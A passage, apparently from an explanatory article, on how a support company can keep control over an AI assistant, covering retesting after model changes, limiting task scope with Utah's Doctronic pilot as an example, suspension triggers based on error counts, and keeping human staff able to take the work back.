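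**A new model starts without a record.** If a supplier replaces the underlying language model, the company can't count the old model's 6,000 clean answers towards the new one's record, however much better the new one is on average. The same applies when someone rewrites the escalation rules or gives the assistant a new connection.

Starting over after every small change would be impractical, so a company can keep a fixed set of old cases, including every known error, and run each new version on them overnight. Supporters then read only the answers that differ in substance. The new version should stay in draft-and-approve until it passes. The company should also add fresh cases regularly, because developers will otherwise tune the assistant to the old ones. This test finds new mistakes quickly, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in real work, so the random sampling has to continue.

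The scope of the task needs the same protection as the model. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes the law professor Michelle Mello, who warns that people approve one use of AI in health care and soon end up with far more than they envisioned. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable medicines to its list. The expansion may turn out well, but a good record with blood pressure tablets is not evidence that it will.

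### Taking authority back

Utah's AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. A support company needs the same power over its own assistant. It should write down in advance when it will use that power, because people who have announced a success tend to find reasons to wait for more data.

One severe error should be enough to suspend the task until someone has found the cause. For milder errors, the company can set a number that triggers suspension. If the limit is 1% and reviewers check 60 cases a month, an assistant exactly at the limit would average 0.6 errors in those cases and make three or more in only about 2% of months. Three errors in one month are therefore a reasonable trigger. A supporter who sees something alarming should also be able to stop the assistant on that task immediately and explain why afterwards.

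It is harder to make sure there are still people who can take the work back. Suppose the assistant answers 130 tickets a day and each would take a supporter ten minutes. Taking them all back would add about 22 hours of work a day, enough for three more full-time supporters. If the company has dismissed the people who used to do this work, a manager who discovers a fault has to choose between keeping a faulty assistant and leaving tickets unanswered, and she will be tempted to decide that the fault isn't so bad. Utah could face a similar problem if it closed the Doctronic pilot, since patients who came to Doctronic because they had no doctor would still have none.

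A company can limit the damage by withdrawing one task at a time, which is another reason to transfer tasks separately. It can also permanently leave a share of each task with supporters, so that they stay in practice and the company has a current measure of human performance. It can rehearse by switching the assistant off for one morning a year and seeing how long the pharmacies wait.
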